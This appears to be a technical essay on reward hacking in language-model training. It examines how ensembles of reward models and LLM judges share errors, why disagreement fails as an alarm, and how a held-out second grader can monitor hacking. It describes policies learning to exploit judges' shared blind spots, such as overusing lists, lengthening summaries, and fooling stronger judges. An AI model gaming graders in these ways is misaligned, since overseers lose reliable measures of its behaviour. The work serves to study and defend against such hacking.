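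Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate inconsistent human raters. When a system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the true score never started to fall under the two cautious formulas, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious formulas also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent this decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably hurt performance.

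All five models had the same pretrained base, which made them more likely to err together. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained five new models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them was used to select the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining rated that response much higher than the others did. When used to pick summaries, an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

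Disagreement between the reward models grew during reinforcement learning, as an alarm would require, but every model in the ensemble missed five kinds of reward hack. In one, about half of a chat model's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. In another, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses unlike any in their training data. A policy tends to produce such responses during training.

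### What the scores can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ that belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, then for $J$ judges

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

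where $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and $D$ measures how far the judges' scores spread around that average. The shared part doesn't appear in $D$ at all. Take three judges whose errors have a total variance of 1. If 0.1 of it is shared, the average score has an error variance of 0.4 and the disagreement is 0.6. If 0.9 is shared, the error variance rises to 0.93 while the disagreement falls to 0.07. The panel has become much less reliable and looks much more united.

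No analysis of the scores can detect an error that every judge shares. If every judge overrates long lists of warning signs by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if such answers really were one point better. This is the same problem as in Moya and colleagues' worlds with identical logs. Adding judges doesn't remove the shared error either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that independent errors average out as an ensemble grows, but the trained policy approaches the one that the shared bias would produce.

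Afrin and Shihab also warn that measuring shared errors with a stronger judge can mislead. If researchers subtract that judge's score from each weaker judge's score, the stronger judge's own mistakes appear in every difference and look like errors that the weaker judges share. Their remedy is to use two references whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, and to count only the errors that appear against both.

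### How often models share mistakes

When two of today's models are both wrong, they often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more than 33% of the time. This makes little difference to a trainer, because a mistake that two graders both accept is just as easy to exploit when it comes from a tempting option.

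Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. A formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

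With $k = 9$ and $\bar\phi = 0.391$, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

Ambiguity explains little of this overlap, even though many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, where the answers are fixed.

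Rubric judges also tend to err together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no text. Although Jev works differently from a language model that reasons before answering, three language models repeated its mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts on the marks where it was most confidently wrong, compared with 50.3% if the errors were independent. For a similar classifier from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better.

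Human raters had disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may not be errors. The overlap was also smaller on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to the pregnancy question. The language models there still repeated 44.4% of the Perplexity classifier's confident errors, nearly twice the 24.8% expected if the graders erred independently.

### What makes a second grader different

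Choosing a second grader from another developer does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 within a family. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9, and asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more mistakes even when their developers differ, so a more accurate second grader may catch more errors overall but still miss the ones the first grader misses.

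A judge from a different model family than the policy isn't reliably harder to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using various judges without reference answers as the reward. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of the policy's wrong answers, a Llama judge of similar size accepted 76%, and an OLMo judge accepted 89%. The Qwen judge probably accepted the fewest because it was the most accurate of the three at the start.

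Giving the second grader different information seems more promising. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which models trained on their own majority votes. When a proof checker had to confirm the majority answer, one model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, nearly the same as its 35.56 with the true answers. Using a tool-based verifier to weight the votes improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Using it to discard answers made results worse. These experiments support the idea only indirectly, because they measured the results of training rather than the overlap in the graders' errors.

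A rubric is also outside information, but two graders who read the same one can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch gave all their judges identical criteria, and on six of seven datasets Jev and the language models were harsher on average than the human raters. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the raters followed conventions the criteria left out. For the pregnancy question, giving the training judge the rubric and the second grader a doctor's reference answer would therefore be better than giving both the rubric.

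People are the most independent graders available. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators of about the same size would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. Doctors also share some mistakes, but they didn't learn them from the same web text as the policy.

### The self-teacher as a second grader

A self-teacher shares all its weights with the policy, so any difference between the two comes from the extra text in the self-teacher's prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated one another's picks even when they shared only their pretraining.

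The self-teacher's agreement with the policy is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. If the policy treats ibuprofen as safe in late pregnancy and nothing in the prompt contradicts this, the self-teacher makes the same error. Disagreement is stronger evidence of a mistake, because only the added text can have caused it, and it is stronger still when that text comes from outside the verifier, as a physician's rubric does. Even then, some disagreements may concern only wording, as Kara and Ersoy found with reference solutions.

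Training makes the problem worse when the self-teacher's weights follow the student's, because the self-teacher then picks up each new habit that the reward encourages. Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. A frozen copy of the original model doesn't pick up new habits, so it is better for monitoring, even where a moving self-teacher is better for learning. The self-internalization gap compares the current policy with itself under a rubric, so it has the same weaknesses as a moving self-teacher.

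### How many alarms are false?

Suppose the training judge has accepted 1,000 responses, and 5% of them are hacks. A second grader checks all 1,000. It rejects 10% of the good responses and 80% of the hacks, or only 30% of the hacks if it shares many of the training judge's blind spots.

| | Second grader rejects 80% of hacks | Second grader rejects 30% of hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
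| Good responses flagged | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are hacks | 40 of 135 (30%) | 15 of 110 (14%) |
| Hacks among unflagged responses | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 35 of 890 (3.9%) |

Even the good grader is wrong about 70% of its flags, because there are 19 good responses for every hack. Penalising every flagged response would mostly punish good responses. For half its flags to be correct, the grader would have to reject no more than about 4% of good responses.

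The flags are more useful for deciding what a doctor should read. Thirty accepted responses chosen at random would contain one or two hacks. Thirty flagged ones would contain about nine with the good grader and about four with the grader that shares the judge's blind spots. Worryingly, the bottom row of the table shows that when the graders share blind spots, a response that passes both is nearly as likely to be a hack as one that has passed the first and hasn't been checked by the second.

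### Watching the trend

A trainer who wants to know whether hacking is spreading doesn't need each flag to be right. If the second grader rejects a share $d$ of hacks and a share $f$ of good responses, and hacks make up a share $h$ of the accepted responses, the flagged share is

$$F = f + h\,(d - f)$$

With $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, the flagged share rises from 13.5% to 31% as hacks go from 5% to 30% of responses. The false-alarm rate $f$ stays constant, so the increase comes from the hacks. In samples of 300 responses, this rise is far too large to be due to chance. With $d = 0.3$, the flagged share rises only from 11% to 16%, a difference that could easily fail to show up clearly in two samples of 300.

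All this assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay fixed, which there is good reason to doubt. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If a policy's hacks become more convincing, so that $d$ falls from 0.8 to 0.3 while their share grows sixfold, from 5% to 30%, the flagged share rises only from 13.5% to 16%.

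The flagged share can also rise even when hacking doesn't, as in the earlier example of a judge that penalises long lists. If hacks stay at 5% but the second grader starts rejecting 30% of the good answers, the share rises to 32.5%, slightly more than in the run where hacking spread.

Measuring $d$ and $f$ once, on a convenient sample, is not enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on material from 15 directories, but it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

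A sounder approach is to have someone read a few flagged and a few unflagged responses at each checkpoint. If 30% of the flagged sample and 1% of the unflagged sample are hacks, and the second grader flags 13.5% of responses, the overall share is 0.135 × 30% + 0.865 × 1%, or about 4.9%. This calculation doesn't use $d$ or $f$, so it still works when they drift. The unflagged sample is needed even though it contains fewer hacks, because mistakes that both graders share can be found only there.

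### Should the second grader be part of the reward?

A trainer who has a useful second grader will naturally want to train on it, since leaving it out means knowingly training on a worse reward. If only responses that both graders accept earn a reward, the share of hacks among rewarded responses in the example falls from 5% to 1.2%, but 95 good responses lose their reward. Coste and colleagues' results show that this kind of caution can work well and that it permits a much weaker KL penalty.

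The trouble is that training goes on to search for the ten hacks that fooled both graders. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage for a simple kind of search that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates. On average, if the judges have no constant bias on the prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $v$ bounds the variance of the panel's average error. With 10 candidates, this is about 2.1 standard deviations of that error, and with 1,000 it is 3.7. Adding graders makes $v$ smaller, but only down to the variance of the errors they share, whereas a long training run keeps extending the search.

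Training on both graders also makes their disagreement unreliable as an alarm. Responses they disagree on no longer earn the full reward, so the policy learns to avoid them. Disagreement then falls whether the policy has improved or has learned to exploit mistakes the graders share. Coste and colleagues' penalty on disagreement has this effect directly, because it lowers the reward when the reward models disagree.

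Another grader then has to be kept out of the reward, and its independence matters as much as its quality. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking, because the larger reward model's mistakes came from data that had also been used to train the reward.

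*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B learned response patterns that fooled stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. According to Gupta and Joshi, it won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a version of Arena-Hard. The judges that supplied the reward had learned from the written reasoning of the "gold-standard" judge used for evaluation. This made them better judges, but it probably also let the policy learn indirectly what the gold-standard judge overrates.

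Choosing a checkpoint by the held-out grader's scores also makes that grader a slightly less reliable check, because the choice favours checkpoints it happens to overrate. Choosing among 20 checkpoints is far less dangerous than training on a grader's scores for thousands of updates. Reusing the same grader to tune one run after another is riskier than choosing once.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to supply the reward and the stronger GPT-5 for most of the evaluation, and two people each labelled 120 items to check the judges. Since both models come from OpenAI and probably share many mistakes, the human labels are the most valuable part of this setup. However, the people used the same rubrics as the judges, so their labels could show whether the judges applied the rubrics correctly but not whether the rubrics measured the right things.

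For medical advice, a strong judge is probably best used in the reward. Wang found that larger judges within a model family were harder to fool, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, exploited credits rose with a weak training judge but not with a strong one. Keeping the strong judge out of the reward to monitor a weak one would improve the alarm but produce a worse policy. The trainer should instead hold back a few hundred verdicts from doctors on whole answers, made without the rubric, because a policy can't easily learn to exploit a grader whose verdicts never affect its training.
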